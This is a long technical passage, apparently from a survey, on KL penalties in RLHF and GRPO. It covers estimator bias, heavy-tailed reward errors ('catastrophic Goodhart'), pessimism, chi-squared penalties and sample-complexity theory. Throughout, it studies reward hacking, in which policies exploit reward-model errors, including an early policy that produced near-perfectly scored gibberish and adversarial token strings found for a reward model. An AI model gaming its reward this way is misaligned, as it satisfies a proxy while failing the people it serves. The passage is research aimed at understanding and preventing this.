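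*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that GRPO drifts less and forgets less than supervised fine-tuning. But the correlation between drift and forgetting across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, so a linear fit on drift explains about 27% of the variation in forgetting. The two papers differ on how well KL divergence predicts forgetting.

The penalty is still needed when the reward is wrong. Ziegler and colleagues' policy also learned from its own samples, yet without a penalty it ended up producing gibberish that scored almost perfectly. Even if training finds the policy closest to the starting model that satisfies a faulty reward, that policy can still be far from the starting model or useless.

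### When the gradient doesn't match the penalty

Comparing coefficients across these runs is harder than it looks, because training code can estimate the KL divergence correctly and still push the policy in the wrong direction. Write w = π_ref(y)/π(y) for a sampled response or token. The two most common estimators are

K1 = −log w and K3 = w − 1 − log w.

K1 is the log-ratio of policy to reference probability that RLHF traditionally subtracts from the reward. K3 adds w − 1, where w is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. This term averages zero under the policy, so both estimators average to the KL divergence. K3, which GRPO uses in the loss, is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample than K1.

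Changing the policy's parameters changes an estimator's average by changing both its value for each response and how often each response occurs. Putting the estimator in the loss captures only the first effect, because the software treats the samples as fixed, while putting it in the reward captures only the second. For K1, the first effect averages to zero, so putting it in the reward gives the exact gradient, but neither placement gives the exact gradient for K3.

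The earlier example with two answers shows the size of the error. The reference policy gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Let the model have one parameter, the log-odds of A. Raising it changes log π(A) at a rate of 0.1 and log π(B) at a rate of −0.9. With K1 in the reward, the average gradient is

0.9 × 0.588 × 0.1 + 0.1 × (−1.609) × (−0.9) = 0.198.

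Training subtracts the penalty, so a positive value pulls the policy back toward even odds. The last column of the table gives the behaviour Shah and colleagues saw in language models trained on their own current samples.

| Estimator | Placement | Average gradient in the example | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | 0.198 (exact) | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | 0 | Often unstable |
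| K3 | Loss | 0.400 | Stable |
| K3 | Reward | −0.202 | Partial or complete collapse |

K1 in the loss applies no penalty on average but still adds noise. K3 in the reward pushes this policy further from the reference. K1 would add 1.61 to the reward for a sampled B (before multiplying by β), whereas K3 subtracts 2.39, so the policy gives B even less often, although it already gives B too rarely.

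GRPO puts K3 in the loss, where its gradient is that of the forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π) at each token. Here it pulls about twice as hard as the intended penalty. But if the reference policy gave B a probability of only 0.01 and training had raised it to 0.5, the intended penalty would pull with a strength of 1.15 and K3 with only 0.49. K3 is therefore too weak in the case that matters most for reward-model errors, where the policy often produces text that the reference policy almost never would. *DeepSeek-R1* and *Scaling Up RL* use this version, so a coefficient in those papers penalises drift differently from the same coefficient in earlier RLHF projects.

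Other implementations avoid the error. Adding either estimator to both the reward and the loss recovers the right gradient, up to a scale factor, as long as the samples come from the current policy. *EMA Policy Gradient* shows that a third estimator, K2 = ½(log w)², gives the right gradient for a single token when used in the loss, even though it misestimates the divergence itself. In the example it averages 0.285, while the true divergence is 0.368.

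Shah and colleagues found that K1 in the reward also led to better models than K3 in the loss. At β = 0.05, the relative gains for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model were 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside its training domain. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, they were 16% and 4%. Shah and colleagues attribute the difference to the biased gradient. But accuracy fell as β rose with either estimator, and K3 can constrain the model more strongly at the same β, so part of the gain may come from a weaker penalty. Comparing the two at the same KL divergence would help separate these explanations.

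## Theorems on when staying close is not enough

The experiments so far used particular reward models, so they don't show in general which reward errors a KL penalty can protect against. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this question mathematically. It writes a response's proxy reward as V + X, where V is the true reward (called utility in the paper) and X is the reward model's error. The answer depends mainly on how often enormous errors occur.

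### Rare responses with enormous scores

The error X is *heavy-tailed* if the probability that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, meaning that e^(at) P(X > t) goes to infinity for every a > 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while financial returns are a well-known heavy-tailed example.

Take a Pareto distribution in which an error exceeds t with probability 1/t², for any t of at least 1. The average error is 2. Under the reference policy only one response in 100 million has an error above 10,000, but those errors average 20,000. Now suppose a policy produces such responses one time in a thousand and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Its KL divergence is

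0.001 × ln(0.001/10^−8) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/(1 − 10^−8)) = 0.0115 − 0.0010 = 0.0105 nats.

The average error rises by about 0.001 × 20,000 = 20, and the proxy reward rises with it. At β = 0.05, the penalty for this change is 0.0005.

More extreme errors require even less divergence. If the policy produces errors above a million one time in 100,000, the average again rises by 20, but the divergence is only 0.00015 nats. In general, a policy whose errors exceed t with probability c/t raises the average by about 2c, with a divergence of roughly (c/t) ln(ct) nats, which shrinks to zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed proxy reward, some policy has an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. A language model can implement such a policy token by token, because the reward depends only on the finished text and the divergence of a response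 is the sum of its tokens' divergences.

The true reward V hardly changes, since the policy answers almost exactly as before. If V is light-tailed, a vanishing divergence allows only a vanishing gain in V. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If the error has a light tail, a policy cannot raise the average error much while keeping a small KL divergence from the reference policy. For example, if the error follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 under the reference policy, raising its average by 20 requires a KL divergence of at least about 17 nats.

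The Gibbs formula shows the same contrast. Its normalising constant Z is the average of e^(ηr) under the reference policy, and for a heavy-tailed reward that average is infinite at every η. The penalised objective then has no maximum, however strong the penalty. Strictly speaking, a real reward model can't be heavy-tailed, because its limited context length allows only finitely many texts, so one score must be the highest. The theorem still matters in practice if scores look heavy-tailed over the range that training can reach.

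Replacing the KL penalty with simple selection doesn't solve the problem. Suppose we keep only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the responses we keep returns to the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. This happens because a very high proxy reward is then almost always due to a large error, which is unrelated to quality.

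### When weakening the penalty helps

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the true reward of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero if V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit. This is because the Gibbs weight splits into two factors, e^(η(V+X)) = e^(ηV) e^(ηX), so the optimal policy weights V exactly as it would if there were no error. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1, its average rises by η.

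The result fails for some light-tailed distributions. Let X be exponential with mean 1 and V exponential with mean 0.5. At η = 0.9, the Gibbs policy raises the average error from 1 to 10 but the average true reward only from 0.5 to 0.91. For η ≥ 1, Z is infinite and no optimum exists. The result therefore requires tails lighter than those of every exponential distribution, such as the tails of a normal distribution.

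Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models to see which kind of tail their scores have. One was an OpenAssistant model built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia, and the other was the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, but random strings are a poor stand-in for text from a reference policy.

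Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also used an attack algorithm to search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored about 2.2, but Llama would almost never write it, since its log-probability was about −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. For the same divergence, a policy could always give a response from the highest-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's responses. The search covered only Starling and a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it can't exclude heavy tails elsewhere. A light-tailed score doesn't strictly prove that the error is light-tailed, though the exceptions are contrived.

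If reward models are light-tailed, why did Gao and colleagues see true reward fall? Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails. Responses with high errors may be bad precisely because of the features that earn them a high score, as with an answer that a reward model overrates for its padding. (They also allow that OpenAI's reward models may have heavier tails than the open ones.)

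Assumptions weaker than independence often don't guarantee that selecting for higher proxy scores will keep raising true reward. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true reward is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses with a true reward between −1 and 1 have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all others have no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its tails are light. But only mediocre responses can have large errors, so extreme scores come almost entirely from them. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true reward approaches 0 as the score threshold rises. The limit should be 1, because a mediocre response near the top of its range needs a slightly smaller error to pass the threshold. Either way, true reward stops growing, whereas under independence it would grow without bound.

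### Whether training would find these policies

Training may never reach a policy with a huge proxy reward and almost no divergence, even if one exists. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that many other kinds of policy also score well, and that the outcome depends on how training proceeds. They think it more likely that proxy reward and divergence would both grow, in which case true reward could grow too. Reinforcement learning also reinforces only the responses it samples. A run of a million samples has about a 1% chance of including a response with a probability of one in 100 million, although training might make that response more likely by first reinforcing milder errors.

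They are more worried about training with a fixed KL budget, as with the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used. In their informal argument, a policy can adjust the quality of its ordinary responses, how often it exploits the reward model, and how large the error is when it does. With the divergence held constant, it can increase that error only by exploiting less often or by lowering the quality of its ordinary responses. Once the proxy reward is already very large, quality contributes little to it, so the policy loses less reward by lowering quality. They don't prove that training behaves this way.

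A bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but clipping the reward to bound it can introduce another error. A stock-trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

### One comparison against a thousand

The theorems on heavy tails take the reward model's error as given. When the data are fixed, we can use the number of comparisons behind each score to see where to expect large errors. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and the first with the third once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, there is a 27% chance that the judge prefers the third response in that one comparison. If that happens, the reward that best fits the data puts the third response infinitely far above the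 first, because every increase in the gap makes the one observed choice more probable.

In practice, limits on training keep the gap finite. Suppose the fitted scores are 1, 0 and 6, and the reference policy gives the third response a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest evenly. As in the earlier example with one overrated response, the Gibbs policy's true reward rises from 0.50 to 0.60 at η = 1, then falls to 0.02 at η = 2, because the policy then gives the third response 97% of the time.

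The penalty holds the third response back because it is rare, but doesn't account for how little data its score is based on. The first response's score is based on about a thousand comparisons and the third's on one, yet the Gibbs formula treats both scores the same way. *Pessimism* corrects this by subtracting a margin from each score that is larger when the score is more uncertain, so that a score based on little data can't be high just by luck. Coste and colleagues used a practical version of this idea when they took the lowest score from an ensemble.

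### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that a different penalty can supply the pessimism. They start from a measure of how well the reference policy's data cover a policy π, the *coverage coefficient*

C(π) = Σ_y π(y) [π(y)/π_ref(y)].

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If a policy always gives the same response, its coefficient is 2 when the reference model gives that response with probability 0.5, and 1,000 when that probability is 0.001.

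The coefficient limits how badly the reward model can mislead a policy. Let e(y) be the reward model's error on response y. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

Σ_y π(y) |e(y)| ≤ √C(π) × √(Σ_y π_ref(y) e(y)²).

The last factor is the typical error on the reference policy's own responses, which training on comparisons of those responses makes small. If it is 0.1, the average error is at most 0.2 for a policy with a coefficient of 4 and at most 3.2 for one with a coefficient of 1,000. The second bound is uninformative if rewards range from 0 to 1.

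The KL divergence grows with the logarithm of the ratio, so it increases far more slowly than this limit. Moving all probability to a one-in-a-thousand response gives a KL divergence of 6.9 nats. For a one-in-a-million response it is 13.8 nats, twice as much, while the limit on the error is 32 times as large. The *chi-squared divergence*, χ² = C(π) − 1, increases in step with the coefficient. (Huang and colleagues use half this value.) In the Pareto example, both policies have a chi-squared divergence of about 100, although their KL divergences are tiny. If the error has a finite variance σ², a policy can raise the average error by at most σ√χ². The variance in the Pareto example is just barely infinite, so a chi-squared penalty doesn't fully protect against heavy tails either.

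χPO changes one line of DPO. Where the DPO loss has log(π/π_ref), χPO has π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref), with limits on extreme values. This change combines the chi-squared and KL penalties. The KL penalty is needed because a pure chi-squared optimum can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which would break the step that lets DPO do without a reward model. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.05, the optimum under the combined penalty raises any response's probability by at most a factor of about 21, up to a constant, whereas the KL penalty alone allows a factor of 485 million.

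Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example of four responses, worked out here for 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent response a probability of 0.5, a poor one 0.499 and two rare ones 0.0005 each. The decent response is worth 0.5 and the poor one 0. One of the rare responses is worth 1 and the other 0, but the learner doesn't know which. There is about a 14% chance that no comparison includes a rare response, in which case the learner can only guess. Suppose it guesses wrong.

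At β = 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare response 96% of the time and earns a true reward of 0.02. It gives the decent response far less often than the reference policy did, even though that response was in the data. With the combined penalty at the same β, the policy gives the decent response 99.4% of the time and the worthless one 0.5%, and earns a true reward of 0.497.

A stronger KL penalty would have avoided most of this damage. At β = 0.15, the KL-penalised policy gives the decent response 94% of the time and earns 0.47. This small example therefore shows only that the KL penalty needs more careful tuning. Huang and colleagues use a more elaborate construction to extend the failure to every β.

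They prove that χPO's true reward falls short of any other policy's by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is the other policy's coefficient and n is the number of comparisons. A number of comparisons proportional to C/ε² is therefore enough to come within ε of that policy. The reference data need to cover only the policy one hopes to match. For methods without pessimism, the requirement generally depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent. The guarantee is limited in practice because the best β depends on C, which nobody knows in advance, and because the bound grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as similar bounds for the Bradley-Terry model do.

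### Where the actions lead

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, arrive at the chi-squared divergence in a different way. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, which in RLHF is the supervised model. *Reward hacking* occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's.

Rescale both rewards so that each has mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, and let their correlation be ρ. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. A new policy can't raise the remainder's average above √χ². This gives

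gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)].

With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 0.9 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375. If the same proxy gain required a divergence of 4, the guaranteed minimum would be −0.375, so the policy might be worse than the one it started from. Anyone who knows the correlation can check whether a given policy has a positive guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that such a policy exists.

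The divergence in this theorem compares *occupancy measures*, the distributions of situations each policy encounters and actions it takes over time. The usual penalty in reinforcement learning compares only the choice of action in each situation, and small differences in those choices can add up over a long task. In a simulation of people with type 1 diabetes, the proxy reward gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step had almost the same action distribution as the base policy, but it took patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

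They tested the penalties in several environments, using a second neural network to estimate the difference in occupancy. Higher is better in the table, which shows the median true reward over five random seeds. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
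| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |

Each result uses the coefficient that gave the highest true reward, but a developer without access to the true reward couldn't choose it this way. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, occupancy penalties improved on the base policy, whereas penalties on actions prevented disaster but brought no real improvement.

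In ordinary RLHF, a prompt is the only situation and a complete response is the only action, so the two kinds of penalty coincide. That leaves the choice between KL and chi-squared, which made little difference. The medians were 16.81 and 16.94, and the KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27 across seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues expect occupancy to matter more once developers train language models on long conversations and tool use, where the model's actions affect what it sees next.

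### A cautious reward with the ordinary penalty

A more recent line of offline theory keeps the KL penalty and builds the pessimism into the reward estimate. The learner has n scored responses drawn from the reference policy. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse an algorithm called KL-PCB in the simplest case, with S prompts and A possible responses to each. The algorithm averages the scores of each response and subtracts the margin

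√(4 log(2SA/δ) / N),

where N is how often the response appears in the data and δ is the accepted chance of failure. An unseen response gets a score of −1. The algorithm then applies the Gibbs formula to the lowered scores.

This can be applied to the four responses of Huang and colleagues, with 1,000 scored responses in place of comparisons and δ = 0.1. Suppose neither rare response appears in the sample. The decent response appears about 500 times, so its score drops by 0.19, from 0.5 to about 0.31. Both rare responses get −1. At β = 0.05, the ordinary KL policy gave the worthless response 96% of the time, while this policy gives the decent response more than 99.9% of the time. The KL penalty caused trouble in that example because the reward estimate ignored uncertainty.

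Pessimism also reduces the amount of data needed if we measure success on the penalised objective. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, proved that the learner comes within ε of the best policy with a number of samples proportional to η/ε, multiplied by factors for coverage and for the complexity of the reward class. The data need to cover only the best policy well. Earlier analyses either needed good coverage of every policy to reach a 1/ε rate or reached only 1/ε² with good coverage of the best one. Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 takes ten times as much data at a 1/ε rate and a hundred times as much at 1/ε².

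The faster rate comes from the shortfall identity, by which a policy π falls short of the optimum by (1/η) KL(π‖π*). Near the optimum, this shortfall grows with the square of the reward error. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and η = 2, a learner that overestimates the gap between the rewards by 0.1 ends up with a policy that falls short by 0.00095. Halving the error to 0.05 cuts the shortfall to 0.00025, about a quarter of what it was. Estimation errors typically shrink like 1/√n, so the shortfall shrinks like 1/n. With pessimism, coverage of the best policy is sufficient, because a response that the best policy rarely gives can do harm only if the learner overrates it, which pessimism guards against.

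Zhao and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can avoid the coverage factor. Coverage here is C*, the largest factor by which the best policy raises any response's probability above its probability under the reference policy. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, C* is at most e^η, but it can be much smaller. For instance, if every good response has a reference probability of at least 10%, C* is at most about 10.

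Ji and colleagues then found how the achievable shortfall depends on the strength of the penalty. Up to constants and logarithms, it is

η S A C*/n when η is below √(n/(S A C*)), and √(S A C*/n) when η is above it.

Matching lower bounds show that no algorithm can do substantially better in either case. Suppose there is one prompt with ten responses and C* = 4, so that S A C* = 40. With 100,000 samples, the switch between the two rates is at η = 50. The common setting β = 0.05, or η = 20, is below it, so the shortfall is about 0.008 rather than the slower rate's 0.02. With 10,000 samples, the switch is at η = 16, so the same β gives only the slower rate, which holds even without a KL penalty. Without pessimism, the bound is much worse at this setting. The one that Ji and colleagues cite for a method using the raw reward estimate also falls as 1/n, but it replaces coverage with a factor of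 e^η, which is 485 million at η = 20.

The faster rate doesn't contradict the 1/ε² in Huang and colleagues' guarantee, because that guarantee is for true reward without the penalty. To get within ε of a well-covered policy's true reward, a learner using the KL objective has to make β roughly as small as ε, because otherwise the penalty itself lowers true reward too much. η is then about 1/ε, so η/ε becomes 1/ε² again. The faster rate therefore helps someone who wants the penalised optimum itself, perhaps to preserve variety or fluency.

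These theorems also assume that the true reward is one of the functions the learner considers, and that errors in the feedback average out. Under these assumptions, more data eventually corrects every mistake about a covered response. But more data would not have corrected the labellers' apparent preference for copied sentences in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, because that preference was in the labels.

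Zhao and colleagues obtained the 1/ε rate without pessimism or any coverage factor for penalties whose defining function is *strongly convex*. The chi-squared penalty is one of these, because its curvature is the same at every ratio π/π_ref. The KL penalty's curvature is one divided by that ratio, so it shrinks as the policy gives a response more often than the reference policy did. As with KL, the rate applies to the objective that includes the penalty.

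The forward divergence KL(π_ref‖π) is relevant to reasoning models because GRPO's usual KL estimator has the same gradient. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, proved the first 1/ε guarantee for it, again using pessimism. In the simplest case, their upper bound on the number of samples needed is proportional to η S A (C*)²/ε, and their lower bound is proportional to η S A/ε. As with the usual direction, the slower rate returns when the penalty is weak. It remains open whether the forward penalty makes the factor (C*)² necessary or a tighter proof could remove it.

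## Why early online theory gave the penalty no credit

In the offline setting, a KL penalty combined with pessimism lets a learner come within ε of the best penalised policy with about 1/ε samples instead of 1/ε². The online setting needs different proofs because the learner's own responses determine what feedback it gets. Until late 2024, those proofs gave almost the same guarantees with the penalty as without it.

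### A bandit problem with prompts

In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees the reward for that action only. In a *contextual* bandit, the learner also sees some information before each choice. Theorists model online RLHF this way, with the prompt as the context and the whole response as the action. In each round, the learner receives a prompt, samples one or two responses from its current policy, receives a noisy score or a Bradley-Terry preference, and updates its reward estimate and policy. Real projects run these rounds in batches, as Ziegler and colleagues did.

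Let π_t be the policy in round t and π* the Gibbs policy for the true reward. The *regret* after T rounds is

Regret(T) = Σ_t [J(π*) − J(π_t)].

J includes the penalty, so drifting too far from the reference model counts as a loss even if the responses are good. In the earlier example, with two equally likely answers, rewards of 1 and 0, and β = 0.5, a learner that always gives the better answer falls short of the maximum J by 0.063 in every round, so its regret after 1,000 rounds is about 63.

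*Sample complexity* is the number of samples a learner needs to produce one policy within ε of the best. A regret bound implies a bound on sample complexity, because at least one of the T policies must be as good as the average. If regret grows like √T, the average shortfall shrinks like 1/√T, so getting within ε of the best takes about 1/ε² rounds.

### Why a learner has to explore

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A with reward 0 and B with reward 1, and the reference policy gives B once in 22,000 times. At β = 0.05, the best policy almost always gives B and scores 0.5 after the penalty, while the reference policy scores about 0. A learner that starts from the reference policy and samples two responses per round will nearly always compare A with A, which gives it no information. On average, B first appears after about 11,000 rounds. At β = 0.01, B could be as rare as one in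 5 × 10²¹ and the best policy would still score 0.5, but the learner would almost certainly never find it.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove a general version of this for online DPO, which repeatedly applies DPO to comparisons of the current policy's responses. For any β below about 0.087, there is a two-response problem in which every policy it produces may stay at least 1/8 below the best for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01 but only six at β = 0.05, so the theorem matters mainly for weak penalties.

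A learner avoids this trap by *exploring*, which means trying responses because it is uncertain about them. Many of these responses turn out to be bad, so the learner has to balance exploration against *exploitation*, which means giving the responses that already look best. The penalty doesn't solve this problem, because it pulls the policy toward the reference policy, which rarely produces B.

### What practice reported and what the proofs promised

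In their 2025 paper on logarithmic regret, Zhao and colleagues argue that theory had fallen behind practice. They cite a 52-billion-parameter Claude model and DeepSeek-R1, which they say improved substantially with "only tens of thousands of samples or thousands of training steps", and open chatbots trained with DPO and similar methods on fewer than 100,000 samples. All of these methods derive from the penalised objective, and Zhao and colleagues contrast their efficiency with that of standard deep reinforcement learning.

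This evidence shows that fine-tuning can be efficient, but not that the penalty is the reason. Pretrained language models already answer many prompts well before fine-tuning, whereas many deep reinforcement learning systems start untrained. Some large reasoning runs also learned well without a penalty. Sample counts vary widely too. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps with 16 responses to each question, which required at least 166,000 responses. According to Xiong and colleagues, Meta's Llama 2 project used 1.5 million existing comparisons and collected about 1.4 million more.

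Still, the theory obviously failed to reflect how easy learning becomes under a very strong penalty. The best policy is then almost the reference policy, which the learner already has. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the reference policy falls short of the best penalised policy by at most η/8, where η = 1/β. At β = 12.5, it is within 0.01 of the best before the learner has received any feedback. Yet for ε = 0.01, a bound of 1/ε² gives 10,000 samples, ignoring constants, the same number as with no penalty.

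### The bound of Xiong and colleagues

Xiong and colleagues were among the first to analyse the penalised objective; most earlier theoretical work on learning from preferences had studied maximising reward alone. They assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the prompt and response, with unknown weights that the learner estimates from comparisons by maximum likelihood.

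Their algorithm uses two policies. The *main agent* is the Gibbs policy for the current reward estimate, which is pure exploitation. The *enhancer* supplies the other response in each comparison and is chosen to make the comparison informative. It is the policy whose difference from the main agent is most uncertain given the data so far, among those whose KL divergence from the main agent, multiplied by β, doesn't exceed that uncertainty.

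With this exploration, the algorithm needs no existing dataset with good coverage. It comes within ε of the best policy after about

d²/(γ²ε²)

comparisons, where γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley-Terry curve over the allowed range of rewards. The slope matters because when one response is far better than another, judges nearly always choose it, and their choices say little about the exact size of the gap. If the curve's argument ranges from −1 to 1, 1/γ² is about 26. With only ten features and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 26 million comparisons. An upper bound doesn't show that a learner needs that many, but this one is far from the tens of thousands reported in practice. It also doesn't contain β.

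In their language-model experiments, Xiong and colleagues compared learning from a fixed set of 77,000 comparisons with starting from 25,000 and collecting 52,000 more online. They report that online exploration improved the model. But they kept β at 0.1 throughout, so we can't determine from these runs what the penalty contributed.

### Where the proof loses the penalty

Write r* for the true reward, r̂ for the estimate and π_t for the Gibbs policy of r̂. By the shortfall identity, if r̂ were correct, π* would score lower than π_t by β KL(π*‖π_t). Correcting for the errors in r̂ under each policy gives

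J(π*) − J(π_t) = E_π*[r* − r̂] + E_π_t[r̂ − r*] − β KL(π*‖π_t).

The first two terms depend on the reward errors, and the last, the KL term, can only reduce the shortfall. Xiong and colleagues keep the KL term in their theorem but never use it to improve the rate. Their proof doesn't show how large it is, so anyone who wants a guarantee has to treat it as zero, which leaves the error analysis of an ordinary bandit.

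That analysis bounds each round's error by the learner's uncertainty about the responses and adds up the uncertainties. In the simplest case, where each response has its own feature, uncertainty about a response falls like 1/√n after n observations. Over 10,000 observations, 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … is about 199, close to 2√10,000. With d features, the same argument gives a regret bound of about d√T/γ. For more general classes of reward functions, d is replaced by the *eluder dimension*, which measures how often the learner can still mispredict new data. The squares of the uncertainties add up far more slowly, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is only 9.8 over the same 10,000 observations. A proof that could bound the shortfall by squared errors would therefore give a much smaller regret bound.

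In their 2025 paper, Zhao and colleagues blame the discarded KL term for the loss. A small example suggests that dropping it is only part of the problem. Return to the learner that valued the better of two equally likely answers at 1.1 instead of 1, with β = 0.5. Its shortfall breaks down as follows:

| Part | Value |
|---|---|
| Error under the best policy, E_π*[r* − r̂] | −0.08808 |
| Error under the learner's policy, E_π_t[r̂ − r*] | +0.09003 |
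| KL term, −β KL(π*‖π_t) | −0.00100 |
| Shortfall | 0.00095 |

Dropping the KL term alone only doubles the result, to 0.0019. The two error terms nearly cancel, because the best policy gives the better answer 88% of the time and the learner's policy does so 90% of the time. The standard proof for an *optimistic* learner, which deliberately overestimates rewards it is unsure of, loses this cancellation. It replaces the first error term with zero, since optimism ensures it can't be positive, and keeps the second. The resulting bound is 0.090, about 95 times the true shortfall.

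The penalty keeps the two policies close together. A small error in the estimate then changes the probabilities only slightly, whereas without the penalty it can make the learner switch entirely from the best response to another one. This is why the squared errors of the offline proofs can appear here too. The proof of Xiong and colleagues treats the two error terms together, but then replaces the best policy with the enhancer's, which is at least as uncertain relative to the main agent. It too does not use how close the learner has come to the best policy.

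### An exploration bonus for DPO

The algorithm that Xie and colleagues propose, XPO, explores without a separate enhancer. In each round it compares a response from the current policy with a response ỹ from the reference policy. It then trains on all the comparisons so far by minimising the DPO loss plus

α Σ_i log π(ỹ_i),

where α sets the strength of exploration. This term is lower when the policy gives the reference policy's responses less probability, so it pushes probability toward other responses. The DPO loss pulls back wherever the comparisons show that those other responses are worse.

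This works as optimism because, by the Gibbs formula, a policy trained with DPO contains an implicit reward estimate, β log(π/π_ref), which is correct up to a constant for each prompt. Lowering the probability of familiar responses raises the estimated value of the best policy, so the learner acts as though responses it hasn't tried might be good. XPO depends on the penalty because without it the policy would not contain a reward estimate.

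The number of samples XPO needs is still proportional to

C_cov log|Π| / ε²,

with an additional factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards, as is usual for Bradley-Terry feedback. |Π| is the number of policies the model could represent. C_cov, the *coverability*, measures how well the best possible sampling distribution covers all of them, whereas the usual coverage coefficient asks this of the reference policy. In the example where B appears once in 22,000 times, a distribution that gave A and B half the time each would cover every policy within a factor of 2. C_cov is then at most 2, while the reference policy's own coefficient is 22,000. XPO thus removes the exponential dependence on 1/β that can defeat online DPO.

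The 1/ε² rate was enough for Xie and colleagues, who were mainly interested in small β, where the policy can move far enough from the reference to find new behaviour and a guarantee on the penalised objective also gives a guarantee on reward alone. They remark in passing that tighter bounds should be possible for large β. In a preliminary experiment, XPO used less preference data to match versions of DPO that don't explore deliberately, which is evidence for the exploration bonus but not for the penalty.

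### A fast rate when only the final policy counts

The tighter bounds they had in mind follow the work of Tiapkin and colleagues, who had already proved a faster rate in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023). Their learner first imitates an expert's demonstrations and then uses the resulting policy as the reference for a KL penalty. They study decisions made over H steps, with S possible situations and A possible actions. With β as the penalty coefficient, their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best penalised one after about

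H⁵S²A/(βε)

episodes, where an episode is one complete run of H steps. A similar result, with d² in place of S²A, holds when rewards and transitions are linear in d features.

Tiapkin and colleagues use this to show how a good reference policy reduces the number of samples needed, even when the goal is reward alone. With N demonstrations, the imitating policy's divergence from the expert shrinks like 1/N. The penalty then lowers reward by at most about β/N, so β can be as large as εN, other factors aside, and the bound becomes 1/(ε²N). With a hundred demonstrations, the bound is therefore a hundred times smaller than when learning from scratch.

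Their result is for *pure exploration*, also called best-policy identification. The learner can try anything during training, and only the policy it returns at the end counts. Regret also counts every poor response during training, which would matter to a company collecting feedback from real users. XPO's guarantee is comparable in that it also concerns a single good policy, but it covers much more general models. For a language model that writes token by token, every possible beginning of a text is a separate situation, so S is enormous. Even the factor H⁵ is about 8 million for a text of 24 tokens.

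### Sampling in two stages

*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, November 2024) gave the first 1/ε rate for online RLHF with general reward models by analysing a simple algorithm. The algorithm samples m responses from the reference policy, collects scores for them, fits a reward model and computes the corresponding Gibbs policy. It then samples n responses from this policy, collects scores again, refits the reward model to all the data and returns the new Gibbs policy. It uses no bonus for uncertainty. A version for preferences works the same way.

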